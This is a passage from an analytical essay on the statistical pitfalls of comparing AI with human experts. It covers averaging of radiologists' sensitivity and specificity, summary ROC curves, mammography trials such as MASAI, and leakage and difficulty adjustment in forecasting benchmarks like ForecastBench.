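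Like the pass mark in MBABench-2.0, the employee standard isn't a measured human score. Epoch had also removed a simple chart-making task because one model could already do it most of the time. Including it as a twelfth task, with a score of 100%, would have raised an average of 65% to about 68%. Removing it makes sense for a test of what AI can't yet do, but makes the result less representative of the job.

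The Remote Labor Index, which tests AI on freelance projects such as architecture and video editing, has a similar limit. Human evaluators compare each AI product with a paid professional's, and the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that the best model matched or beat the professional on 15.8% of projects. Nobody knows how often a second professional would match or beat the first, but the rate is surely below 100%.

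### Rules for cases, keys and grading

Researchers should draw cases from the work the claim is about, and keep the easy ones and those AI already handles. A study of a diagnostic test, for example, needs healthy patients as well as ill ones. Chandra and colleagues asked for the hardest problems their specialists could devise, but they didn't reject a problem because AI could solve it. Researchers who want a harder set can report its score alongside the score on a representative sample.

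At least two experts should write each key independently. After the test, they should recheck every key that either the people or the AI disputed, without knowing which side gave which answer. They should also check a random sample of the undisputed keys, because people and AI can make the same mistake. Both sides then need a new score on the same corrected questions.

The marking scheme should subtract points for wrong, harmful or wasteful additions, and researchers should set the size of the penalty before they see any answers. They can repeat the scoring with smaller and larger penalties and report the size at which the AI's lead disappears, if it does. If the job calls for a short answer, the AI and the people should have the same length limit. Otherwise, researchers can ask both for a short version and a full one, and see whether the result changes.

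Graders should mark human and AI answers together, in random order and in the same format. Rewriting the answers to hide their source can change their meaning, so someone should compare a sample of the rewritten answers with the originals, as Brodeur and colleagues did with 100 lists. Researchers should ask the graders to guess the source of each answer, and should report how often the guesses were right. If the human answers come from an earlier study, the new graders should mark them again.

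## Summarising many readers: the error in averaging sensitivity and specificity

When a diagnostic study has several readers, each with their own sensitivity and specificity, researchers need to summarise the group's performance to compare it with the AI system's. Most average the sensitivities and the specificities separately. Oakden-Rayner and Palmer (2020), in *Docs are ROCs*, argue that this makes readers look less skilled than they are. Averaging doesn't lower the AI's result in the same way, so the comparison favours the AI. They cite a systematic review in which at least 70% of the publications comparing people with AI reported such averages.

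### Why the average falls below the curve

Two equally skilled readers can fall at different points on the same ROC curve if one worries more about missing cancers and the other about false alarms.

That curve is steep at first and then flattens. When a strict reader starts to lower the threshold, the first extra cases they call positive are the most suspicious of those left. Many of these are diseased, so sensitivity rises quickly with few extra false positives. Each further step adds less suspicious cases, which are more often healthy, so the curve rises more slowly. Because its slope keeps falling, the curve bends towards the top left corner of the graph, and a straight line between any two of its points runs below it.

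The average of two readers' operating points is the midpoint of such a line, so it lies below the curve. Adding a third reader moves the average a third of the way along the straight line from that midpoint to the third reader's point. This line starts below the curve and ends on it, so every point in between is below the curve too. The same step works for each further reader. In symbols, if f(x) is the sensitivity at a false-positive rate of x, then for n readers:

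(f(x₁) + … + f(xₙ))/n ≤ f((x₁ + … + xₙ)/n)

The two sides are equal if all the readers use the same threshold. If the readers also differ in skill, the inequality holds for the average of their curves, as long as their thresholds are unrelated to their skill.

### Three equally able readers and a weaker AI

Suppose a reader has some level of suspicion about each case. These levels are normally distributed, with a mean of −1 for healthy cases and +1 for diseased cases, and a standard deviation of 1 for both. The distance between the means, called d′ ("d prime"), measures how well a reader can tell the two groups apart. Three readers each have a d′ of 2 but use different thresholds. An AI system has a d′ of only 1.7.

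| | Threshold | Sensitivity | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient reader | −1 | 97.7% | 50.0% |
| Middle reader | 0 | 84.1% | 15.9% |
| Strict reader | +1 | 50.0% | 2.3% |
| Average of the three | – | 77.3% | 22.7% |
| AI at the same false-positive rate as the average | – | 82.9% | 22.7% |
| Any of the readers at that false-positive rate | – | 89.5% | 22.7% |

The last two rows use the formula for this model's ROC curve, sensitivity = Φ(d′ + Φ⁻¹(false-positive rate)). Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal distribution below x, and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of Φ.

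At the AI's false-positive rate, any of the three readers would beat the AI by more than six points of sensitivity, yet the AI seems to beat the "average reader" by almost six. The AUC, which is Φ(d′/√2) in this model, ranks them correctly, at 0.921 for each reader and 0.885 for the AI.

The error grows as the readers' thresholds become more spread out. If the thresholds follow a normal distribution with standard deviation s, the average point lies on the curve of a reader whose d′ is smaller by a factor of √(1 + s²). The table shows the result for readers whose true AUC is 0.921.

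| Standard deviation of thresholds | False-positive rates of the middle two-thirds of readers | AUC implied by the average point |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | All 16% | 0.921 |
| 0.25 | 11% to 23% | 0.915 |
| 0.5 | 7% to 31% | 0.897 |
| 1 | 2% to 50% | 0.841 |

If a study publishes every reader's false-positive rate, the range of those rates therefore gives a rough idea of how much averaging has distorted the comparison. If the rates run from 11% to 23%, averaging has probably understated the readers' performance only slightly, but if they run from 2% to 50%, it could easily have reversed the result.

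### When the average is the right number

Oakden-Rayner and Palmer quote the statisticians Gatsonis and Paliwal, who call it "not methodologically defensible" to draw statistical conclusions from averages of readers' sensitivity and specificity. That judgement is right for claims about readers' skill but too strong for claims about a service.

Suppose a hospital assigns each patient at random to one of the three readers in the example. It would detect 77.3% of diseased patients and raise false alarms for 22.7% of healthy ones, which are the readers' average rates. If it replaced the readers with the AI, it would detect 82.9% of diseased patients with the same number of false alarms. Its patients would be better off, even though every reader is better than the AI at telling diseased cases from healthy ones.

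The hospital would gain more by training its readers to use a common threshold, which would raise detection to 89.5%. When the AI beats the readers' average, the hospital can't tell from that result whether its readers lack skill or disagree about when to act.

### Summary ROC curves

Medical statisticians already had a method for combining results at different thresholds, because hospitals that study the same test often apply it differently. They fit a summary ROC curve to the results of all the studies. The same method can summarise a group of readers if each reader is treated as a study. In a blog post that shares the paper's title, *Docs are ROCs*, Oakden-Rayner recalls trying several ways to fit a curve to groups of doctors before Palmer asked whether the problem was just meta-analysis.

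Researchers count each reader's true positives, false negatives, false positives and true negatives. Standard software then fits a curve through the readers' operating points and calculates the area under it for comparison with the AI's AUC. Oakden-Rayner and Palmer recommend a random-effects model, which, unlike a fixed-effects model, allows for differences between readers beyond chance and the choice of threshold.

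They applied the method to several well-known studies. The table shows three of them, with 95% intervals where available.

| Task | Readers | Readers' summary AUC | AI's AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognising skin cancer in photographs | 22 dermatologists | 0.97 (0.96 to 0.98) | 0.94 |
| Finding any abnormality on a knee MRI | Radiologists and orthopaedic surgeons | 0.953 (0.937 to 0.969) | 0.937 (0.895 to 0.980) |
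| Finding pneumonia on a chest X-ray | 4 radiologists | 0.73 (0.66 to 0.83) | 0.77 |

The skin cancer study, by Esteva and colleagues, plotted an "average dermatologist" who fell inside the AI's curve and so appeared worse than the AI. But when Oakden-Rayner and Palmer used their fitted summary curve as a guide, only four of the 22 dermatologists were worse than this average, so it does not describe a typical member of the group. On the summary curve, the dermatologists perform slightly better than the AI.

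The knee study had found no significant difference between doctors and AI, and the new analysis gives the same result. For pneumonia, the radiologists' average was already close to the summary curve, so averaging made little difference to the estimate, but the uncertainty changed. Rajpurkar, Irvin and colleagues had reported that their system was significantly better than the radiologists, but its AUC lies well inside the radiologists' interval. The system may still have been better, but four radiologists and about 60 cases of pneumonia were too few to show it.

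Oakden-Rayner and Palmer also re-analysed a mammography study by McKinney and colleagues, in which each radiologist had read a different set of women's images at work. The point for their average sensitivity and specificity fell below the 95% band around the summary curve. Only a few radiologists, who had read a small share of the cases, did worse than that average.

### Limits of the method

Oakden-Rayner and Palmer estimated each reader's results by eye from published graphs, except for one study with 301 readers, which had released its raw data. Small errors in these estimates should matter little when the points are spread across the graph. They matter more near the top left corner, where a shift of one or two percentage points is large compared with a reader's error rate.

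The shape of the curve is a bigger problem. The AUC covers every possible threshold, including many that no reader used, so the method has to extrapolate. Oakden-Rayner and Palmer used a model in which sensitivity equals the false-positive rate raised to a power θ, which makes the AUC 1/(1 + θ). The three readers in the example have a true AUC of 0.921, but fitting this model to each reader separately gives 0.968 for the lenient reader, 0.914 for the middle one and 0.845 for the strict one. Averaging their values of θ gives an AUC of 0.906, fairly close to the true value. The errors partly cancel out when a group includes both strict and lenient readers, but not when everyone uses a similar threshold.

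These errors are larger than the 0.03 gap between the dermatologists and the AI. The re-analysis is therefore good evidence that the published average understated the performance of the dermatologists, but much weaker evidence that they were better than the AI. Researchers can avoid most of the extrapolation by comparing sensitivities only at false-positive rates within the readers' range.

More recent evidence suggests that AI and dermatologists diagnose skin cancer about equally well. HealthDay's *AI achieves comparable melanoma diagnostics to dermatologists* describes a review of 11 prospective studies, in which dermatologists had a sensitivity of 78.6% and a specificity of 75.2%, compared with 80.9% and 75.6% for AI. Most of the studies had a high risk of bias, mainly because doctors had already selected the lesions as suspicious.

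Oakden-Rayner also concedes that summary curves still underestimated performance in some simulations, and that the method treats readers as if they were separate studies, although they usually read the same cases. If those cases happen to be easy, every reader's score goes up, and the interval doesn't account for this. The dermatologists' interval of 0.96 to 0.98 is therefore probably too narrow.

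### Confidence ratings

Researchers can also ask every reader to rate their confidence, for example from 0 to 100. Using each rating as a threshold produces a full ROC curve for each reader, and established methods can average these curves without the error described above. Oakden-Rayner and Palmer accept this approach for mammography, where radiologists already score images on a scale at work.

They object to confidence ratings for most other tasks, because doctors normally decide whether to treat or take a biopsy without giving a number. Oakden-Rayner cites work by Gur and colleagues showing that ratings bunch at the two ends of the scale, so readers are in effect still answering yes or no. In a review by Dendumrongsup and colleagues, all 51 imaging studies used confidence ratings, including 31 on tasks where doctors don't use them in practice. An unfamiliar scale may also change how people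 read, much like the laboratory effect.

Researchers can ask readers for ratings or for yes-or-no decisions. Ratings provide data on the shape of each reader's curve, although the question is artificial. Yes-or-no decisions are realistic, but the researchers then have to assume the shape. A study can collect both by asking for the decision first and the rating second. If the AI leads on one analysis and trails on the other, the result depends on the method, and the researchers shouldn't claim a win for either side.

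### Why a few readers can't stand for a profession

Averaging also tends to produce confidence intervals that are too narrow. Researchers often pool the readers' answers and calculate the margin of error as if one person, whom Oakden-Rayner calls an "uber-reader", had given them all. This calculation accounts for chance in which cases were included but not in which readers took part.

Suppose four readers each judge 60 different diseased cases and their average sensitivity is 80%. Pooling gives 240 answers and a margin of error of about five points either way. But suppose that true sensitivity varies between readers with a standard deviation of 10 points. The standard error of the average is then:

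√(0.10²/4 + 0.8 × 0.2/240) = 0.056

This makes the margin 11 points. In practice, the researchers have to estimate the variation between readers from only four people, and the usual correction for such a small group raises the margin to about 18 points. An AI system with a sensitivity of 88% would look significantly better than the readers under the pooled calculation, but not under either of the other two.

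Adding cases barely narrows the margin that includes variation between readers. With 120 cases per reader, it is still about 10 points, even before the correction for the small group, while the pooled margin falls below four. Recruiting 16 readers, with 60 cases each, would bring the wider margin down to about six.

In the pneumonia study, Rajpurkar, Irvin and colleagues gave the radiologists an average F1 score of 0.387, with an interval from 0.33 to 0.44. The F1 score combines sensitivity with the share of positive calls that are correct. According to Oakden-Rayner, the band around the summary curve covers sensitivities from 0.3 to 0.7 at the radiologists' average false-positive rate. That range is much wider, although the two measures aren't directly comparable.

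Ignoring variation between readers is legitimate if the claim concerns only the people who took part. A hospital that tests its own four radiologists may not care about any others. But a headline such as "AI beats radiologists" is a claim about radiologists in general. *Bayesian Uncertainty Quantification of Breast-Cancer Pathology AI Agreement* (2026) recommends that studies state whether their conclusions apply to the observed readers or to a future population of readers.

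### The AI's threshold

An AI system also needs a threshold to make a decision, and the choice of threshold can change whether it appears better than the people it is compared with. *Performance of a Breast Cancer Detection AI Algorithm* (Chen, Taib and Darker, 2023) compared a commercial system with 552 people who read mammograms for Britain's National Health Service, using 120 difficult examinations from a quality-assurance scheme called PERFORMS. Of these readers, 315 were radiologists and most of the rest were radiographers, and the 552 made up 68% of all readers in the screening programme (RSNA, *AI Performs Comparably to Human Readers of Mammograms*, 2023). The trade publication AuntMinnie reports that every reader in the programme has to take the test, so the sample is unlikely to consist mainly of enthusiasts.

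The system scored each breast for suspicion of cancer. The researchers evaluated it at the threshold its developer recommends and at two lower thresholds chosen to match the readers' average sensitivity or specificity.

| | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| 552 readers, average | 90% | 76% |
| AI at the developer's threshold (10.38) | 84% | 89% |
| AI matched to the readers' sensitivity (3.055) | About 90% | 77% |
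| AI matched to the readers' specificity (2.905) | 91% | About 76% |

At the developer's threshold, someone could report either that the AI misses more cancers than the readers or that it raises far fewer false alarms, but only the difference in specificity was significant (P = 0.003; for sensitivity, P = 0.34). At the matched thresholds, the AI and the readers perform almost equally. The system is the same in every row, and matching tests skill better because it holds one kind of error constant. RSNA's press release gives only the matched results in its text, although a hospital that buys the system would probably start with the developer's setting.

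Chen and colleagues could match the thresholds only after seeing how both sides had done on the test, whereas a hospital has to choose a threshold before it knows who has cancer. Cancers were also far more common in the test than in ordinary screening. Having 552 readers doesn't make up for the small number of cases. The AI's sensitivity was measured on 70 breasts with cancer, so its margin of error at the developer's threshold is about nine percentage points. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the test sets were too small to demonstrate equivalence.

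The AI's AUC was 0.93 and the readers' was 0.88, but the difference was not significant (P = 0.15). It may also overstate the AI's advantage. In the normal model used above, the readers' average sensitivity of 90% and specificity of 76% correspond to an AUC of 0.92, and averaging 552 readers will have pulled that point below their typical curve.

A much larger study in Denmark also matched thresholds. *Population-wide evaluation of artificial intelligence and radiologist assessment of screening mammograms* covers 249,402 screenings and compares AI with the first of the two radiologists who read each one. The result depended slightly on which measure was matched. With sensitivity matched, the AI's specificity was 97.5% and the radiologists' was 97.7%, a statistically significant difference that amounts to roughly 500 extra false alarms. With specificity matched, the AI was comparable to the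 radiologists on all the measures of accuracy.

Reviews sometimes present a different threshold as greater skill. A table in *AI in Point-of-Care Imaging for Clinical Decision Support* lists one system as "AI superior" because its sensitivity was 87%, compared with 76% for ten radiologists. But its specificity was only 70%, compared with their 82%. In the normal model, these results give AUCs of 0.88 for the AI and 0.87 for the radiologists. The AI mainly called more cases positive, which the radiologists could also have done.

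Some AI leads are too large for these explanations. In *Screening mammography performance according to breast density*, an AI system had a sensitivity of 67.1% and a specificity of 93.0%, compared with 69.9% and 77.6% for radiologists. The difference in sensitivity was not significant. The reported AUCs of 0.80 and 0.74 are equal to the average of sensitivity and specificity, so each still depends on a single threshold. The normal model removes that dependence and gives a larger lead, with AUCs of 0.91 for the AI and 0.82 for the radiologists. Averaging could explain a lead that large only if the radiologists' thresholds varied even more than in the last row of the table of spreads above, so the AI was very probably better at this task.

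### How common weak comparisons are

*Artificial intelligence versus clinicians* (Nagendran, Chen and colleagues, 2020) reviewed studies published between 2010 and June 2019 that compared AI with doctors on medical images. Of the 81 non-randomised studies, only nine were prospective and six took place in a real clinic. The median number of experts per study was four. In 61 of the abstracts, the researchers stated that AI was at least comparable to clinicians. Nagendran and colleagues judged 58 of the studies to be at high risk of bias, most often because of the analysis.

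Nagendran and colleagues did not estimate how much the scores would change in better studies, but one of the two randomised trials they found suggests they can change a lot. An AI system for diagnosing cataracts in children had been 98% accurate in an earlier, non-randomised test. In the trial it was 87% accurate, compared with 99% for senior consultants.

Nagendran and colleagues also warn that including non-experts can lower the human average and make AI look better. This has since happened in *Diagnostic Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence in Predicting Anti-VEGF Treatment Response*, a review of AI that predicts how patients with a diabetic eye disease will respond to treatment. One of its tables gives the conclusion "100% favor AI", based on two studies. In one of them, the AI's sensitivity was 80.9%, while retina specialists reached 86.3% and junior residents 34.0%. The review compared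 the AI with the average of the two groups, 60.2%, which put it about 21 points ahead even though the specialists had higher sensitivity.

Newer reviews describe similar weaknesses. In *A systematic review and meta-analysis of diagnostic performance comparison*, Takita, Kabata and colleagues (2025) reviewed 83 studies of diagnosis by generative AI up to June 2024 and rated 76% of them at high risk of bias. Only 17 compared the models with physicians. The models were about as accurate as non-experts and 15.8 percentage points less accurate than experts. That result is out of date because current models are much stronger, but the assessment of the studies is still useful. Takita and colleagues found no significant difference between the results of studies at high and low risk of bias, so the risk-of-bias rating alone is a poor guide to how much a result is inflated.

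Zhao, Packer and colleagues reviewed 34 studies in which radiologists read scans with and without AI, in *Diagnostic accuracy of artificial intelligence-assisted radiology assessment of cancer*. The median number of readers was 5.5, and there were concerns about bias in half of the studies. The review combined the studies using summary ROC curves, which is a sound method. But when a study gave only individual readers' results, the reviewers averaged those first, which can still introduce the error of averaging sensitivity and specificity. Because they did this for readers both with and without AI, the error probably distorts their comparison less than it would distort a comparison between people and AI.

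Some studies have used larger groups of readers. *Externally validated and clinically useful machine learning algorithms to support patient-related decision-making*, a review of cancer studies, reports an average of 12 clinicians per model. But the number ranged from 1 to 109, and a few large studies can raise the average without changing the median, so this is weak evidence that the typical study has improved.

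### Reporting a group of readers

Researchers should publish every reader's counts of true positives, false positives, true negatives and false negatives, and plot each reader as a point on the same graph as the AI's curve. Anyone can then see how much the readers' thresholds vary and recalculate the summary. Researchers should also summarise the results of experts and trainees separately.

For a claim about skill, researchers should compare sensitivities at the same false-positive rate, within the range that readers used. For a claim about replacing a service, they should compare the service's average results with those of the AI at a threshold fixed beforehand on other cases. In both analyses, the margin of error should reflect the number of readers as well as the number of cases, and researchers should use it to decide how many readers to recruit.

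### The MASAI trial

A randomised trial can avoid many of these problems by measuring what happens to patients. The MASAI trial randomly assigned 105,934 women in Sweden to screening with or without AI between April 2021 and December 2022. In the control group, two radiologists read each mammogram. In the AI group, an AI system scored each examination from 1 to 10. One radiologist read examinations scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10, as *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* explains. The system also helped the radiologists detect suspicious areas.

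*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reported the main outcome, the rate of interval cancers. These are cancers that screening did not detect and doctors diagnose before the next screening or within two years of the last one.

| Outcome | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
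| Cancers detected by screening per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The rate of interval cancers with AI was 0.88 times the rate without it (confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). The researchers had decided in advance to accept AI as no worse if the upper limit of the confidence interval was below a 20% increase, and at 18% it just met that standard. The 12% reduction was not statistically significant, so the trial does not establish that AI prevents interval cancers.

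The detection rates come from an earlier analysis. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* summarises it and reports a 44% reduction in the radiologists' reading work. *Augmentation or erosion?* gives slightly different rates, 6.1 and 5.1 per 1,000, because it uses an interim analysis of the first 80,033 women.

The rise in sensitivity was significant (P = 0.031), but much of it came from detecting extra cancers. Sensitivity in this trial is the share of all known cancers that screening detected, so the extra detections would have raised it to 6.4/(6.4 + 1.76), or 78%, even if AI had not reduced interval cancers at all. These detections help patients only if the cancers would otherwise have caused harm. The European panel considers a real benefit likely, because most of the additional cancers were small and invasive and had not spread to the lymph nodes.

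MASAI compares two ways of organising screening. It can't show whether AI reads mammograms better than a radiologist, because at least one radiologist read every examination in both groups. AI could do worse than radiologists when used alone and still improve their results if it detects different cancers. The Danish study suggests that it does. With sensitivity matched, AI alone flagged 126 cancers that later appeared as interval cancers, compared with 39 for the first radiologist, but it detected 86 fewer of the cancers that the screening programme had found.

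The control group also determines where the result applies. A programme in which two radiologists read every mammogram now has good evidence that AI can replace many of the second readings. A programme with one radiologist per mammogram has no second reading to replace, and MASAI did not test how many more cancers that radiologist would find with AI.

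## Comparing forecasters

Forecasting contests avoid one problem of the medical studies, because the answers depend on later events and nobody knows them when the contest begins. But a contest between people and AI is fair only if both sides forecast the same questions on the same date with the same information. Individuals should also compete with individuals, and groups with groups.

### Questions, dates and groups

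The mix of questions can determine which forecaster scores better. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, imagine a test in which half the events have an even chance of happening and half have a 5% chance. One forecaster predicts every rare event perfectly but answers 50% to the rest, for an average Brier score of 0.125 (lower is better). Another has no special knowledge of the rare events but scores 0.15 on the even ones, for an average of about 0.10. If 90% of the events were rare, the first forecaster would do better, scoring 0.025 against the second's 0.058. Raw scores therefore can't rank people and AI systems that answered different questions.

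Forecasting also gets easier as the event approaches. On prediction markets, where people bet on events, the price of a bet serves as a forecast. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) compared prices for 3,175 questions with the prices ten days later. The average Brier score improved from 0.084 to 0.077, so a side that forecasts ten days after its rival could improve its score by about 0.008 from the delay alone.

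Groups have an advantage over their members. Suppose one person gives an event a 90% chance, another gives it 50%, and it happens. Their Brier scores are 0.01 and 0.25, with a mean of 0.13, but their average forecast of 70% scores 0.09. The improvement of 0.04 equals the variance of the two forecasts, and it would be the same if the event had not happened. For any forecasts pᵢ with average p̄, and an outcome y of 0 or 1:

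mean of (pᵢ − y)² = (p̄ − y)² + mean of (pᵢ − p̄)²

Averaging readers' operating points makes them look less skilled, but averaging forecasts before scoring them helps whichever side does it. Comparing the average of 20 AI runs with a typical person therefore favours AI, while comparing a single model with the average of a crowd favours people. The gain is small if the forecasts nearly agree, so averaging five runs of one model will probably help less than averaging the forecasts of five independent people. A group's average can also score worse than its best member, who scored 0.01 in the example.

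### Leakage in tests on past events

A live contest can take months because researchers have to wait for the events. Many use a backtest instead, in which a model forecasts past events as if from an earlier date. The model may have information that nobody had at that date, a problem known as leakage. Leakage favours AI when the people in the comparison made their forecasts before the events.

Sometimes the choice of questions reveals the answer. If researchers in 2025 use only questions that already have an answer, the answer to whether Queen Elizabeth would live to 100 must be no, because she would have turned 100 in 2026. Paleka and colleagues found this flaw in at least 3.8% of the questions in one dataset and at least 10% in another. One question in the first dataset asked whether Sudan would have a civil war before 2036, which could have an answer so early only if the war had already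 begun. Researchers have also written questions from later news articles, including one about whether a body would turn up in a trash can on a particular block in Detroit. Nobody would ask that before the event, and even weak classifiers correctly answered over 80% of the yes-or-no questions in the dataset that included it.

Search engines can leak answers too. Paleka and colleagues searched for Nihon Hidankyo, which won the Nobel Peace Prize in October 2024, and restricted the results to earlier that year. One result was dated January but highlighted the prize. A search for "wuhan" limited to dates before December 2018 prominently featured the city's Institute of Virology, probably because the ranking reflected what became important later.

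A model's official training cutoff, the date its training data supposedly ends, is also unreliable. GPT-4o's is October 2023. When Paleka and colleagues told the model that its cutoff was November, it gave the correct date for a meeting between Presidents Biden and Xi that officials did not announce until November. The researchers could not rule out a good guess, since newspapers had discussed the visit in October.

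Paleka and colleagues did not show how much leakage had raised any published score. Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, measured the effect by introducing leakage deliberately. They trained two copies of a language model on news-style documents about 988 forecasting questions, but only one copy's documents stated the outcomes. They randomly varied the number of documents per question. With none, the copies scored about the same. One document that stated the outcome improved the Brier score by about 0.01, 16 documents by about 0.04, and 64 by 0.063. The original model was uncertain about these questions, so the effect would be smaller on easy ones.

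Even a partial memory of the outcome can greatly improve a model's score. Suppose the model would forecast 40% without any memory of the outcome, and the event happens. Its Brier score would be 0.36. If a vague memory moves the forecast halfway to the truth, to 70%, the score falls to 0.09, which is 75% of the possible improvement. In general, moving a share w of the way to the truth leaves 1 − w of the error. The Brier score squares the error, so the model gets w(2 − w) of the possible improvement.

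Auditors usually check for leakage by comparing a model's scores on events before and after its cutoff. Zhang and Stadie show that this check gives false alarms. They tested five leading models only on events after their cutoffs, whose outcomes the models could not have memorised. Four of the five did significantly better on the earlier of these events, probably because a model legitimately knows more about the period near its cutoff.

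Zhang and Stadie therefore looked for a sudden jump at the cutoff, reasoning that general knowledge goes stale gradually but memorised outcomes stop there. GPT-5.5 had a jump of 0.078 (95% interval 0.057 to 0.124). The leakage per question may be smaller, because in the experiment with two copies the same method gave 0.052 when the true average was 0.024. They found no significant leakage in five other models, but their tests could easily have missed an effect of 0.05.

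### How ForecastBench links 2024 to 2026

Contests about future events avoid leakage altogether. The Forecasting Research Institute runs one called ForecastBench and publishes 500 yes-or-no questions for it every two weeks. Half are "market questions" from prediction platforms, and half are "dataset questions" that software generates from sources such as share prices and counts of riots.

The human baseline is the median forecast of 39 superforecasters, people with exceptional records in earlier forecasting tournaments. They forecast once, in July 2024. According to the institute's *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters*, the latest models have answered none of the same questions. The institute is therefore comparing these models with a past human result, and it has to adjust for how difficult each side's questions were.

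Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, in *How well can large language models predict the future?* (2025), outline the adjustment. For a market question, the institute subtracts the market's own Brier score from the forecaster's. If the market's probability is 70%, the forecaster's is 80% and the event happens, the adjusted score is 0.04 − 0.09, or −0.05. A negative score means the forecaster did better than the market.

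For dataset questions, the institute uses a two-way fixed-effects model. It treats each score as the sum of a question's difficulty and a forecaster's ability, and estimates both from everyone's results. AI models that answered questions from different periods make it possible to compare forecasters across those periods. Suppose the superforecasters beat model A by 0.03 on questions from 2024, and model B beats model A by 0.04 on questions from 2026. The method then puts B ahead of the superforecasters by 0.01.

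That estimate assumes A is equally good on both sets of questions. If A's knowledge is out of date by 2026, the estimate overstates how good B is. The institute limits this problem by leaving models out of the difficulty estimates once they are more than a year past their cutoff. But more models are then needed to link 2024 to 2026, and each link adds error.

The adjustment for market questions assumes that a forecaster's edge over the market is the same on easy and hard questions, but Dominus found that the average forecaster does better against the market when the price is near 50%. Correcting for this barely changed the superforecasters' score, which moved from −0.0173 to −0.0179. The adjustment also assumes that markets were as accurate in 2024 as in 2026. If prices have become more accurate since 2024, the market is now harder to beat, which puts the AI systems at a disadvantage.

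The institute tested its method on simulated forecasters whose true ability it knew. Dominus reports that the adjusted ranking had a correlation of 0.91 with the true ranking, compared with 0.64 for unadjusted Brier scores. The method is clearly better than ignoring difficulty, but a simulation can't show that the real links between 2024 and 2026 are sound.

Readers also need to compare scores from the same day. The leaderboard converts adjusted scores into an index, where higher is better, using the average difficulty of all the questions so far. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* reported in April 2026 that superforecasters led the nearest AI system on market questions by 80.3 to 75.8. By August the superforecasters' index had fallen to 75.6, although their forecasts had not changed, and the best AI system had 76.6. Comparing the April human score with the August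 AI score would still show a human lead of 3.7 points.

### The claim of parity

In October 2025, Bastani and colleagues reported adjusted Brier scores of 0.081 for the superforecasters and 0.101 for the best model, GPT-4.5. They projected that AI would catch up in November 2026. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that AI probably already had. The top system came from Cassi AI, and others from xAI and Google DeepMind were also statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters. On market questions, Cassi's system ranked above the superforecasters, which no AI system had done before.

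The institute tested whether each system was as accurate as the superforecasters. The P values were 0.41 for Cassi's system, 0.16 and 0.15 for two from xAI, and 0.14 for Google DeepMind's. None is significant, but a small human lead could easily produce such values, so they don't show that the systems are as accurate. Cassi's lead on market questions could also easily be due to chance. In Dominus's data, Cassi's system beat the market by 0.022 and the superforecasters beat the market by 0.017, each with a margin of error of about 0.017. The superforecasters' figure comes from only 57 questions, which count for as much in the overall score as the 521 dataset questions.

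A commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's forum post about the 2025 results objected that the benchmark compared a single model with the median of a crowd, which favours people. The objection applies less to Cassi's system, which is an ensemble.

Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, argues that the comparison favours AI. In *Not So Fast*, it points out that the superforecasters worked largely alone in 2024 and hardly updated their forecasts, whereas they normally discuss questions and revise their answers. Research from the Good Judgment Project found that teams outperform individuals. The baseline combines 39 forecasts but lacks the benefit of discussion, so it probably understates what the company's service can do. The comparison with current models also gets weaker each year, although age doesn't make the 2024 forecasts any less accurate. Superforecasters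 may have improved since then, for instance by using AI.

Good Judgment also objects that many of the questions reward looking up data. The institute agrees that AI may have an advantage on dataset questions, and regards market questions as the better test of judgement. But Good Judgment notes that some market questions also reward looking up data, such as whether Messi would score more World Cup goals than Ronaldo. This objection limits the kind of forecasting the result covers. The leaderboard gives one score for all market questions, so it isn't clear how much of Cassi's result comes from such questions.

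When there are many AI entries, the best one may owe its rank partly to luck. In a survey described in Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*, one respondent warned that "given enough evaluations, eventually one will fall under this mark by chance". Forecasting makes this worse because one event can settle many questions. Suppose every answer depends on an election that either party is equally likely to win. A forecaster who says 50% throughout scores 0.25, where lower is better. One who is always certain that the same party will win scores 0 half the time and 1 the other half, which is worse on average but tops the leaderboard in half of all contests. The institute waits 50 days before it ranks a new system, which removes some of the luck. A single lucky system also can't explain the preliminary results in July, when 17 entries ranked above the superforecasters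 on dataset questions.

### The supplied market price

For each market question, the institute gives the systems on its main leaderboard the market price from ten days before the forecasts are due. A system can do fairly well by copying that price. GPT-4.5's forecasts correlated with the prices at 0.994, and 26 of the 122 matched exactly. Good Judgment complained that the July announcement left open whether the newer systems were doing the same.

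The practice makes the two sides look more alike, because two forecasters who both copy the price will tie, whatever their ability. It doesn't obviously favour either side, since the superforecasters saw the prices too. Dominus calculated how much of the index a forecaster who copied the price would get.

| Forecaster | Index on market questions |
|---|---|
| Always answers 50% | 50 |
| The institute's own test models, without the price | 51.5 |
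| The same models with the price | 68.1 |
| Copies the supplied price | 70.9 |
| Superforecasters | 75.6 |
| Cassi's system | 76.6 |

Copying the market price therefore gains about 20 points over answering 50% every time, and the best forecasters gain only five or six more.

Dominus then tested 527 entries, including the superforecasters, against the market. With so many tests, some entries would appear to beat the market by luck, so Dominus applied the Benjamini–Hochberg correction, which limits the expected share of false findings to 5%. After the correction, 442 entries were significantly worse than the market and none was significantly better.

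The test compares these entries with the price on the day the forecasts were due, which is ten days more recent than the price supplied to forecasters. It is therefore stricter than Dominus suggests in describing the entries as losing to the supplied price. Against the supplied price, 204 of the 273 entries on the published leaderboard scored the same or worse, though this count doesn't test for significance.

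Before the correction, Cassi's system (P = 0.004) and the superforecasters (P = 0.017) beat the market. Dominus considers it fair to report both results uncorrected because other people had already singled out those two forecasters. This reasoning holds for the superforecasters, who were the baseline from the start. But the institute singled out Cassi's system because it had scored well on largely the same questions, so selection still makes its P value too low.

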